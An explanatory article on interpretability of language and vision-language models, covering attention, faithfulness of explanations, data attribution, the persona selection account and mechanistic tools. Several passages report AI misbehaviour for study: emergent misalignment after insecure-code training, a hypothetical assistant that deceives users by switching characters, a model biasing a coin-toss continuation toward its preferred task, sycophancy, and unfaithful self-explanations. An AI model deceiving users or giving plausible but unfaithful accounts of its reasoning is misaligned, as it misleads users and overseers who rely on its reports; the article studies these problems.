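# Explaining large language models and generative AI: mechanisms, multimodal systems and explanations that teach

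## What does it mean to explain an AI model?

Explainable AI, also known as interpretability, is the field of research that tries to explain why AI systems behave as they do. Much of it now concerns large language models, which produce text, and other kinds of generative AI, which produce pictures, sound or robot movements. Engineers set up such a system as a large network of simple arithmetic operations. An automatic training procedure then adjusts the network's numerical settings, its weights, until the outputs fit a huge collection of examples, so nobody writes down the rules by which the system works. Anyone with access to the network can inspect every weight, recompute any output and repeat any experiment exactly. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that knowing all the arithmetic does not amount to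 understanding how the network solves a problem.

### From text to the next token

A large language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Nearly all these models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation in stages.

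A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. Common words stay whole and rarer ones break into pieces, so "Leiden is beautiful in summer." becomes "Lei", "den", "is", "beautiful", "in", "summer" and the full stop. The model stores an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. It looks up the embedding of each token in the text and adds information about the token's position.

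These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation known as attention moves information between positions. The layer computes three further lists for every token: a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how relevant the other token is. For all tokens at once,

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

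where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax function turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so what each token receives is a weighted average of values. In a model that generates text, a token can receive information only from itself and from the tokens before it. This is how the word "bank" comes to have one set of numbers after "river" and another after "savings". Each layer has several of these attention units, or heads, working in parallel, followed by a small feed-forward network that processes every position separately.

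A layer does not replace the numbers that come into it but adds its result to them. The running total at each position is the residual stream, and the list of numbers at one layer and one position is an activation. If $x$ is a token's embedding and $\Delta h_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ adds, the activation after the last of $L$ layers is

$$h_L = x + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta h_\ell$$

To get from there to a word, the model rescales the activation (a step written LN, for layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, a table of weights that gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

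$$p = \text{softmax}(\text{LN}(h_L)\,W_U)$$

A program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. The sum in the middle makes the model easier to explain, because researchers can use it to calculate how much a single layer contributed to a particular word's score. The result is only approximate, since the rescaling depends on the total.

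### From a picture to tokens

A vision-language model is a language model with an image encoder attached. The encoder, often a transformer too, divides a picture into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each. The language model cannot use these lists directly because the encoder was trained differently, so a projector, usually a small network, maps each list into the language model's embedding space. The resulting visual tokens enter the language model alongside the tokens of the user's question, and the same layers process both.

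LLaVA, the textbook's example, joins two existing models in this way. Its image encoder comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give similar numbers to matching pictures and captions. Its language model is Vicuna, and a linear projector connects the two. Reusing trained models is cheaper than training everything from scratch. The design makes the picture available to the language model but does not guarantee that the picture affects the answer.

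### Several answers to one question

Suppose a hospital gives a vision-language model a chest X-ray and the doctor's clinical note. The model answers that the patient's heart is enlarged, and a radiologist asks why it gave that answer.

Van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, adopt the same definition for AI. In van Fraassen's analysis, a why-question has three parts, not all of which appear in its wording. They are a topic (here, the model's diagnosis), a set of alternatives with which the questioner contrasts that topic, and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing would count as an answer.

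Whether an explanation is useful can depend on which alternative the person asking has in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of what the social sciences know about explanation, gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened a door because she was hot. Her being hot explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since heat was a reason to do either. Likewise, the radiologist may be wondering why the model's answer was "enlarged heart" rather than "normal", or rather than "fluid around the lungs". A definite contrast also makes explaining easier. To explain why a model labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to cite the six legs and leave out the eyes and wings.

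Methods for explaining AI models differ mostly in the relevance relation. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by what they score. If the radiologist wants to know which inputs mattered, she can use feature attribution, which scores each word of the note and each region of the image for its influence on the output. The most direct method covers one region at a time with a grey square and records how much the output changes. Methods that need less computation use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. The scores form a heatmap when laid over the X-ray. Two methods can give conflicting heatmaps for the same answer because they approximate the model over different ranges of similar inputs.

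An engineer at the company that built the model may care more about which internal parts produced the answer. Component attribution gives scores to neurons, attention heads or whole layers. Activation patching, sparse autoencoders and the search for circuits are all part of this work.

The cause may also lie in the training data. The simplest test is to remove one example, train the model again and see what changes. Retraining a large model is far too expensive, so most data attribution methods estimate the result instead. Sometimes looking at the data as a whole is enough. For example, Ehsan and Riedl cite a face-recognition system that misclassified women of colour disproportionately often, which the demographic make-up of its training data can explain.

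Finally, the radiologist can ask the model to explain its diagnosis. *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* presents this as an opportunity, since a user can type "Why didn't you answer with (A)?", get a reply in ordinary language and ask a follow-up question. But the model produces this reply through the same next-token computation as everything else it writes, and the reply may have no basis in how the model reached the diagnosis.

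### Faithful and plausible explanations

The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen set no adequate limit on the relevance relation, so almost anything might pass for an explanation. In work on AI, faithfulness serves as a limit. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and as plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can be either one without the other. Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful may be the worst, because people may act on them. For example, a judge may act on a convincing but false account of why a model predicted that a defendant will reoffend.

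The hospital's model could go wrong in this way. Suppose its diagnosis depends only on a sentence in the clinical note that mentions an enlarged heart on an earlier scan, but the heatmap presented as support for the diagnosis highlights the heart on the X-ray. The radiologist finds the heatmap convincing because she would look at the heart herself. If she replaced the X-ray with a healthy patient's and left the note unchanged, she would discover the problem, because the diagnosis would stay the same.

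In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind, in which models classified 1,000 chest X-rays with accompanying text as normal or abnormal. GPT-5, an OpenAI model since superseded, got 83 per cent right. When the researchers swapped in an X-ray from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, it still got 82 per cent right. When they swapped the text instead, its score fell to 18 per cent, far below chance, because its answers followed the wrong text. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, went from 76 per cent to 72 with the wrong image and to 28 with the wrong text. GPT-5 also scored 83 per cent with no image at all, so relying on the text was not a bad strategy here, but a heatmap of the X-ray could hardly have explained those answers.

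Some models do use the image in part. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports results on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays. Four systems used the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label. Another system answered yes whatever the image showed.

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) covered each of 256 patches of an X-ray in turn, recorded how much the model's answer shifted, and compared the resulting map with a heatmap of the model's attention weights. For three versions of MedGemma, the two maps had weak negative correlations, between −0.05 and −0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1. On another set of X-rays the correlations were slightly positive, around 0.06, so the safer reading is that the heatmaps carried almost no information about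 which patches mattered, rather than that they highlighted the wrong ones. LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, had a correlation of 0.14, but this isn't evidence that its heatmaps were good, because 99.1 per cent of its answers were the same without the image. The study also compared heatmaps with regions that radiologists had outlined. Two conventional image classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed this test, which suggests that it can identify a good heatmap.

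According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can judge faithfulness only through proxies such as these tests, each with its own assumptions, and the results vary with the task and the model. Plausibility is much easier to achieve. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that a language model's own explanations are plausible by default, because training on trillions of tokens of human writing rewards answers that resemble human ones.

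### What a mechanism is

Swapping the X-ray shows that the diagnosis depended on the note, but not how the note led to the diagnosis. To explain how, researchers look for a mechanism, a concept with a long history in the philosophy of science. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a starting condition and a finishing one. Its main example is the signal between two nerve cells. One cell releases molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the other cell and change its electrical charge. The entities are the cells, molecules and receptors, and the activities are releasing, diffusing and binding. Organisation matters because the cells must be close together and the steps must happen in the right order. Philosophers have proposed other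 definitions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that they have mostly not tried to give strict necessary and sufficient conditions.

Machamer and colleagues add that when someone draws a mechanism as A→B→C, the arrows stand for activities, and an arrow whose activity nobody can describe is a gap in the explanation. This is a useful standard for AI research. A list of the attention heads that mattered for the diagnosis includes only entities. A mechanistic explanation would also describe how certain heads carried information from the word "enlarged" in the note to the position where the answer begins, and what later layers did with it.

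Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it correctly predicts all of a model's outputs, even if it gets the intermediate steps wrong. For example, a child's method of long multiplication gives the same products as a pocket calculator, but it does not describe what happens inside the calculator. Explanatory faithfulness requires the steps of the explanation to match the model's activations layer by layer.

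Researchers disagree about how finely to divide a model into parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has one idealised explanation, which good explanations approximate. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is a single true way to divide a network. In biology, a neuron's firing is one step in a larger mechanism and is itself produced by a smaller one, the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more mechanistic than the other. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a single computation can have many accurate descriptions at different levels of detail. Williams and colleagues hold that the choice among these descriptions depends largely on what the researcher wants to do, such as control outputs or detect deception.

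### Who asks, and what for

People outside research need explanations for their own purposes. Ehsan and Riedl ask how learning what activates neuron #2142 would help a student who uses ChatGPT for homework. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) makes the general philosophical claim that modeling an explanation requires representing what the listener already knows and which decisions they face. Research on pedagogical explanation starts from the same idea and fits explanations to particular learners.

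Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, illustrate explainability with an imaginary clinic that must decide which patients with chest pain to send for a same-day heart review. The clinic's old rule gives 1 point for an abnormal ECG, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) and half a point for age over 65, and subtracts 1 point if the pain has a clear cause outside the heart. Patients who score 2 or more get the same-day review. A 70-year-old with an abnormal ECG scores 1.5. When the troponin result comes back high, the score rises to 2.5, and any nurse can see why the decision has changed. The clinic then brings in a chatbot. A doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result were different, and it replies that this depends on the overall picture. Its reasons sound sensible but give her nothing to check.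 Pafla and colleagues conclude that designers should speak of explainability only where people can probe a system's behaviour and correct it.

That is a demanding standard, and a large network will rarely meet it the way a four-line scoring rule does. Ehsan and Riedl ask for less: they think an explanation can be worth having without any access to the model's internals if it helps people act, for instance by showing them when to distrust an answer. But such an explanation still needs some check on faithfulness. The heatmap over the heart also gives the radiologist something to act on, yet it would lead her to trust that the model had read the X-ray when it had not.

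## What is there to explain about an assistant or a generator?

The radiologist asked about a single diagnosis, and many standard explanation methods suit a question like hers. LIME and SHAP, two of the best known, vary a classifier's input and record how the score for one label changes. An assistant or image generator produces a text or picture instead of a label. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) describes a label as one decision and a generated text or picture as many, one for each aspect of it. A generated picture contains millions of bits of information to explain, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no classifier's output.

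### 300,000 scores

Suppose a woman describes her finances to an assistant in a 1,000-token prompt. She has credit-card debt at 22 per cent interest, hardly any savings and a job that may end in the spring. The assistant replies with 300 tokens of advice, mainly to pay off the card first, and she wants to know why.

For a classifier, feature attribution would give one score for each of the prompt's 1,000 tokens, which would fit on the screen as a heatmap. But the assistant computed new probabilities for each of the 300 tokens in its answer, so there are 300 heatmaps with 300,000 scores. Each answer token also depends on the answer tokens before it, which adds another 44,850 scores. Most of these scores are about details such as why "the" came after "pay off". The recommendation isn't a token, so it has no score of its own, and adding all the scores into one heatmap would mix the words that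 affected the recommendation with those that affected the currency sign or the polite tone.

A contrast makes the problem smaller, as it did for the beetle and the spider. The woman probably means: why pay off the card rather than save in case I lose my job? Call the advice she received $A$ and the alternative $B$. If $x$ is her prompt and $x_{-i}$ is the prompt without its $i$-th sentence, that sentence's contrastive score is

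$$s_i=\log\frac{p(A\mid x)}{p(B\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(A\mid x_{-i})}{p(B\mid x_{-i})}$$

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so anyone with access to those probabilities can compute it even for an answer the assistant never gave. A prompt of 50 sentences yields 50 scores, one for each sentence. A positive score means the sentence shifted the probabilities towards paying off the card. The sentence about the interest rate probably has a positive score, while the one about her job might well have a negative score. A request for plain English would affect both answers about equally, so its score would be close to zero.

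*The Unheard Alternative* (2025) applies the same idea to speech translation. In its example, a model translating the spoken sentence "I was curious about that, too" has to choose between "curiosa" for a woman and "curioso" for a man. An ordinary heatmap for "curiosa" highlights everything in the recording that helped produce the word, including what conveyed its meaning. A heatmap explaining why the model chose "curiosa" over "curioso" leaves out what the two words share and highlights what affected the choice of gender.

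The method is weaker when the alternative is a whole answer, because somebody has to write $B$, and its wording and length affect its probability. Comparing single words at the point where the answers diverge is more robust, provided the earlier words have not already determined the answer. The woman could also ask the assistant why it chose its answer over $B$, but its reply may not reflect what influenced the choice. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), language models chose between candidates and named a fact that a rejected candidate's profile lacked. Adding that fact to the profile moved the choice only slightly more than adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

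### The rest of the input, and chance

The woman's prompt is only part of what the model processed. The company that runs an assistant usually puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message, and earlier turns of the conversation come next. A separate program may add documents or the results of tools. In Schneider's example, a user writes "search the internet", and the program runs the search and pastes the results into the prompt with an instruction to base the answer on them. If one of those results was an article by a debt adviser, the recommendation may depend more on the article than on anything the woman wrote.

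All of this reaches the model as text, so an engineer can test each part by removing it and running the model again. Ehsan and Riedl note that people can inspect the language model's inputs and outputs in such modular systems, even when they can't inspect the model itself. But users often can't see the system prompt or the retrieved text, so they would look in the wrong place for the cause of an output.

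Chance complicates the test. Kumarage and Saarela point out in *Explainability in Generative AI* (2025) that the older methods assume a fixed output for each input, whereas a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the assistant ran 100 times on the woman's prompt, it might recommend paying off the card in 70 runs and saving in 30. The prompt can explain that split, but not why she received one answer rather than the other, because the tokens are picked at random and could have been different. If removing the sentence about her job changes the split to 90 and 10, that sentence mattered, even though the answer she saw did not mention it. An early random choice can also have large effects, since every later token depends on it.

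Training can produce habits that nothing in the conversation explains. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of a "Nerdy" personality, a feature that changed ChatGPT's style. A reward signal for good answers had accidentally favoured metaphors with creatures in them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, two thirds of the mentions of goblins appeared in the 2.5 per cent of responses written in the Nerdy style. Further training then reinforced the habit and spread it to other styles.

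### Tracing answers to training data

OpenAI had its own training records and an easily recognisable word to look for. Training-data attribution is the general attempt to find the examples behind an output. A common way to estimate the effect of an example without retraining is the influence function, which Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017:

$$I(z,z')=-\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

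Here $z$ is a training example, $z'$ is the output in question, and $L$ is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. The gradient $\nabla L$ shows how the loss would change with each weight, and $H$ is a table of second derivatives that corrects for the way weights interact. A negative result means counting the example more heavily in training would have made the output more probable. Since $H$ has a row and a column for every weight, large models require heavy approximation. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the model slightly towards the generated text and slightly away from it, and record which training texts become easier or harder for it to predict.

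Searching the training data for identical wording takes far less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. It finds the longest passages of an answer that occur word for word in the training data and keeps those made of the least common words. It then fetches up to ten documents for each passage, merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by relevance. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens and takes 4.46 seconds on average for an answer of about 458 tokens. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the system displayed web pages containing the same words, so a user could check the claim and judge the source.

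Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output. The search can also miss a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that the search did poorly on stretches of code longer than 15 tokens once someone had renamed the variables, because each new name breaks the match. The advice to pay off a credit card first has appeared in many wordings, so a matching phrase would be weak evidence of where the assistant learned it.

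Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Xiao and Aranguri (2026), comes closer to a causal explanation. Xiao and Aranguri studied a version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights. The final stages of its training used 378,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better, and afterwards the model complied with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused. For 150 such requests, they ran both the new, compliant answer and the old refusal through the earlier version of the model. They subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the compliant answer to get a direction for each request, then averaged these directions. They did the same subtraction for every training pair, preferred answer minus rejected answer, and ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched this average. Many of the top-ranked pairs had reversed labels, with the harmful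 answer marked as better.

The researchers then retrained the model without the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, and it gave 63 per cent fewer harmful responses. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead cut harmful responses by 78 per cent, with a small loss in mathematics. Twenty other language models had written the training answers, and leaving out everything from the four worst brought the reduction to 84 per cent. The ranking cost about 30 dollars in computing time, against 320 for a gradient-based method and 500 for a language model that judged each pair. Those two methods did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000. The retraining makes this good evidence about causes, though it concerns a habit of the model and not any one answer.

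Attribution scores deserve suspicion unless they are checked by retraining. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a habit in a small model by rewarding it for producing a nonsense word. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded outputs from training had weakened the habit in all three runs, while removing random outputs had changed nothing, so the rewarded outputs were a real cause of the habit. Gradient-based methods picked out the rewarded outputs more than four times as often as chance would. But ranking outputs by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the habit, did at least as well as the best of these methods in two of three runs. A positive result from a finer analysis also disappeared when Nautiyal repeated the analysis on fresh outputs from one of the trained models.

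The choice of attribution method also matters. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families, which relied on gradients, internal activations, separate embedding models or shared words. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods came from the same family, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also consider shared wording a weak basis for explaining what a model learned from instructions, since such training teaches behaviour more than phrases.

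Retraining would settle many of these disagreements, but it takes a lot of computing. The check in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 hours of graphics processor time. Some habits may not come from a small set of sources. Nautiyal cites a finding that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, was so widespread in a training set that filtering it out would have meant discarding much of the data.

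### Is opening the box the right goal?

None of these methods is available to the woman with the credit card. Ehsan and Riedl argue that explainable AI made a mistake in treating "opening the black box" as its main goal. They begin by asking ChatGPT to summarise one of their papers. It invented the authors' names and added a third dimension to a framework that had two, and even Ehsan almost missed the added dimension. The companies that run such models do not let outsiders inspect the weights, and Ehsan and Riedl doubt that seeing them would help most people. They also argue that the system to explain consists of people and a model together, and that much of what determines whether its output is useful lies outside the model.

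Their main example is Aziz, a software seller. A pricing tool recommends a price and lists the factors behind it, Aziz offers that price, and the client walks out. If the tool had also shown him that 65 per cent of his colleagues rejected its recommendations and that a director had sold the product at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts, he could have made a better offer without knowing anything more about the model. Ehsan and Riedl call this social transparency. They also propose breaking a user's question into smaller ones whose answers are easier to check, so that the user can see whether the model is competent. Finally, they propose showing people where the conditions of use differ from those the designers assumed, as when a company trains a system on North American data and sells it in South Asia.

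The argument is convincing about what users need, but less so as a case against looking inside models. The lack of access doesn't apply to developers or to open models such as OLMo. Goodfire's direction came from activations and gave developers something to act on, and users can benefit from the repaired model without seeing its internals. Social transparency would give Aziz a reason to distrust the price, but it wouldn't explain why the tool recommended it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead builds models that are easier to inspect, with scores for human concepts that come from the model's own computation. Even there, the method for tracing outputs to training data searches for similar texts, which the paper describes as a proxy, not a causal account.

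Schneider keeps the technical goal but expects an explanation to achieve more. The table takes the eight demands that Schneider considers new or newly important and applies them to the credit card advice.

| Demand | In the credit-card example |
|---|---|
| Verifiability | The woman can check the advice, for instance by recalculating the interest |
| Lineage | Records show who supplied the model, the data and any retrieved article |
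| Interactivity | She can ask about the part that puzzles her |
| Dynamic content | The explanation covers what is surprising in this answer and omits the rest |
| Cost | The explanation is affordable and does not give competitors free training data |
| Alignment | The explanation is itself helpful, honest and harmless |
| Security | The explanation does not help anyone exploit the system |
| Uncertainty | She learns how confident the system is |

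These demands can conflict. Schneider cites a study in which people negotiated prices with a language model, asked it for its decision criteria and used them to get a better deal, so openness reduced security. Dynamic content is also risky, because Schneider allows a system to select it for plausibility, which could favour a convincing explanation over a faithful one. The survey doesn't discuss in detail how to evaluate explanations, and Kumarage and Saarela, who examined nine reviews of the field, found no accepted standard for doing so. They agree that generative AI needs new methods but add that the older ones can still provide useful insights. The contrastive score supports the latter point, since it uses the old technique of removing part of the input and changes only what the researcher measures.

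### Explanation by character

People often explain behaviour by character, as when they say that someone gave certain advice because she is cautious. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, argue that this also works for AI assistants. The idea is older, and the essay *LLMs roleplay characters* recommends two earlier accounts of it, *Simulators* and *the void*. During pre-training, the first and largest stage, a model learns to continue all kinds of text, including novels, speeches and forum arguments. To do this well, it must represent the people in them, much as a novelist does. Post-training on dialogues then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents,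 so that persona and situation together predict behaviour.

The account makes a prediction about training: the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would give the answers it is trained on. Marks and colleagues compare this to updating on evidence. For a prompt $x$ and a training answer $y$,

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{helpful}\mid x,y)}=\frac{P(y\mid x,\text{malicious})}{P(y\mid x,\text{helpful})}\times\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})}$$

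If $y$ is computer code with a security hole that nobody asked for, a malicious programmer is much more likely to have written it than a helpful one, so the odds shift towards malice. This fits a result called emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code also expressed a desire to harm people. If the prompt explicitly requests insecure code, a helpful programmer would write it too, so the first fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely move. In experiments, adding such requests to the training prompts prevented emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to claim that training does nothing except update on evidence.

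Other work supports parts of the account. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on third-person stories about human characters, and the characters' traits carried over to the Assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits form early in pre-training, and that adding them to the activations still changes the finished assistant's behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) identified features linked to misaligned personas. Strengthening individual features induced misaligned answers in up to 62 per cent of cases. Among a million web documents, those that best matched the features included stories about villains and domination.

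Such an explanation is too coarse for the woman with the credit card. A careful adviser might recommend either paying off the card or saving, so the Assistant's character can't explain the choice between them. It can better explain a pattern across many conversations. Even then, the Assistant may not have a single coherent character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises the worry that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers and gives it values nobody intended.

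Some behaviour is hard to attribute to any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 calculated the sum correctly, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but if every lapse counts as a failed performance, it is hard to say what would refute the theory.

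They also leave open whether the character accounts for all of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour. At one extreme, the model is a neutral simulator and every goal belongs to a character, while at the other, the model has its own goals and the Assistant is a mask. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin toss that would decide the Assistant's next task. It wrote the outcome leading to a task it preferred 88 per cent of the time and the outcome leading to a harmful task 1 per cent of the time. Before post-training, the model typically gave both outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text outside the Assistant's voice, which counts against a purely neutral simulator. However, Marks and colleagues think the traits may have leaked from one character into the rest of the text.

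Between the extremes, a model might have learned a simple rule for switching characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer as Bob whenever the Olympics come up and as Alice otherwise. Bob would honestly say he didn't know, and Alice would never be asked. The assistant as a whole would still deceive its users, and studying either character would not reveal why.

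## How is the mechanism of a text-only language model explained?

Researchers developed most tools for mechanistic explanation on text-only models, and usually tried them first on short prompts with a one-word answer. A standard example is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The correct answer follows from two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. A model could find the state first and then its capital. It could also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, since the two cities often appear in the same texts. The output would be "Austin" in both cases, so you can't tell from the answer alone which happened.

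Gemma 2 2B, a small model that Google released in 2024, is convenient to study because anyone can download its weights. It has 26 layers, and each activation in its residual stream is a list of 2,304 numbers.

### The logit lens

A logit is a token's score before softmax. A model normally computes logits only from the activation after its last layer. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same final step to the activation $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer $\ell$:

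$$p_\ell=\text{softmax}(\text{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U)$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing. The method makes sense because a middle activation in the residual stream is a partial sum of the final one, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

A researcher would apply the lens to the Dallas prompt at the last token, "is", after each of the 26 layers. If "Texas" scored highly from layer 15 and "Austin" only from layer 20, the model would seem to have computed the state first. But the lens only shows that information is present, and later layers may not use it. Failing to find "Texas" would also be inconclusive, because the middle layers may represent the state in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't turn into the word.

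Anthropic's Jacobian lens is designed to correct for this. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here record how small changes in a middle-layer activation affect the later computation. The lens averages these tables over many token positions and uses the average to translate the activation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that some positions add enough noise to spoil the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate table to each group and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly means discarding groups with poor readouts. In their preliminary tests, J++ recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

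### Activation patching

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change that information and see whether the answer changes. Activation patching does this with a second prompt, such as the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", for which the correct answer is "Sacramento". Researchers run the model on the Oakland prompt and save its activations. Then they run the Dallas prompt, replace the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one, and let the computation continue.

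Let $d$ be the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Austin". The effect of a patch is

$$\text{effect}=\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{Dallas}}}{d_{\text{Oakland}}-d_{\text{Dallas}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it did as much as changing the city in the prompt. Before the first layer, replacing the activation at the city's position is the same as changing the word, so the effect is 1. After the last layer, the same replacement has an effect of 0, because the model computes its answer from the activation at "is". Attention must move the information from the city to "is" somewhere between these two points, and patching layer by layer shows where. Patching single attention heads in those layers then shows which heads carry the information.

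However, the method is coarse, because the patch swaps not only the state but also the other differences between Dallas and Oakland, such as size, climate and sports teams. A small effect is also hard to interpret because of self-repair, in which later parts of a model sometimes compensate for a part that researchers have disabled, making the disabled part look less important than it was.

### Sparse autoencoders

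Patching would be more informative if it targeted smaller parts of the model, but many single neurons, the obvious candidates, respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. This is possible because a space of 2,304 dimensions can hold only 2,304 directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more at nearly right angles. Features represented this way interfere little as long as few are active at once.

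A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these features. Researchers train it on millions of activations from one place in the model and leave the model itself unchanged. For an activation $h$, it computes

$$a=\text{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat{h}=W_d\,a+b_d$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list $a$ has one number for each feature, perhaps 16,384 of them for Gemma, and each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction. Adding up the active directions gives $\hat{h}$, an approximate copy of the original activation. Training minimises the loss

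$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |a_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small when the copy is accurate. The second is a sparsity penalty, which is small when few features are active and their activations are weak. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy.

The training loss does not measure whether the features are meaningful. Researchers label them after training by reading the passages that activate each feature most strongly, or they have a language model do it.

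Autoencoders have often been poor copies of the layers they replace. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a single layer of a language model with one of the best autoencoders of that time usually made the model's next-token predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate extrapolates from general trends in training. Tracing a computation through several layers requires an autoencoder at each, which can make the predictions even worse.

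### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features activate one another on one prompt. The features usually come from transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict the output of a feed-forward network from its input. The researchers hold the attention weights and the rescaling at the values they had on this prompt. The influence of an earlier feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then a simple product:

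$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the earlier feature is, and $w_{s\to t}$ is how strongly each unit of that activity affects the later feature. The graph also has a node for each input token and each likely output token, and nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Researchers remove the weak connections and group features with similar labels.

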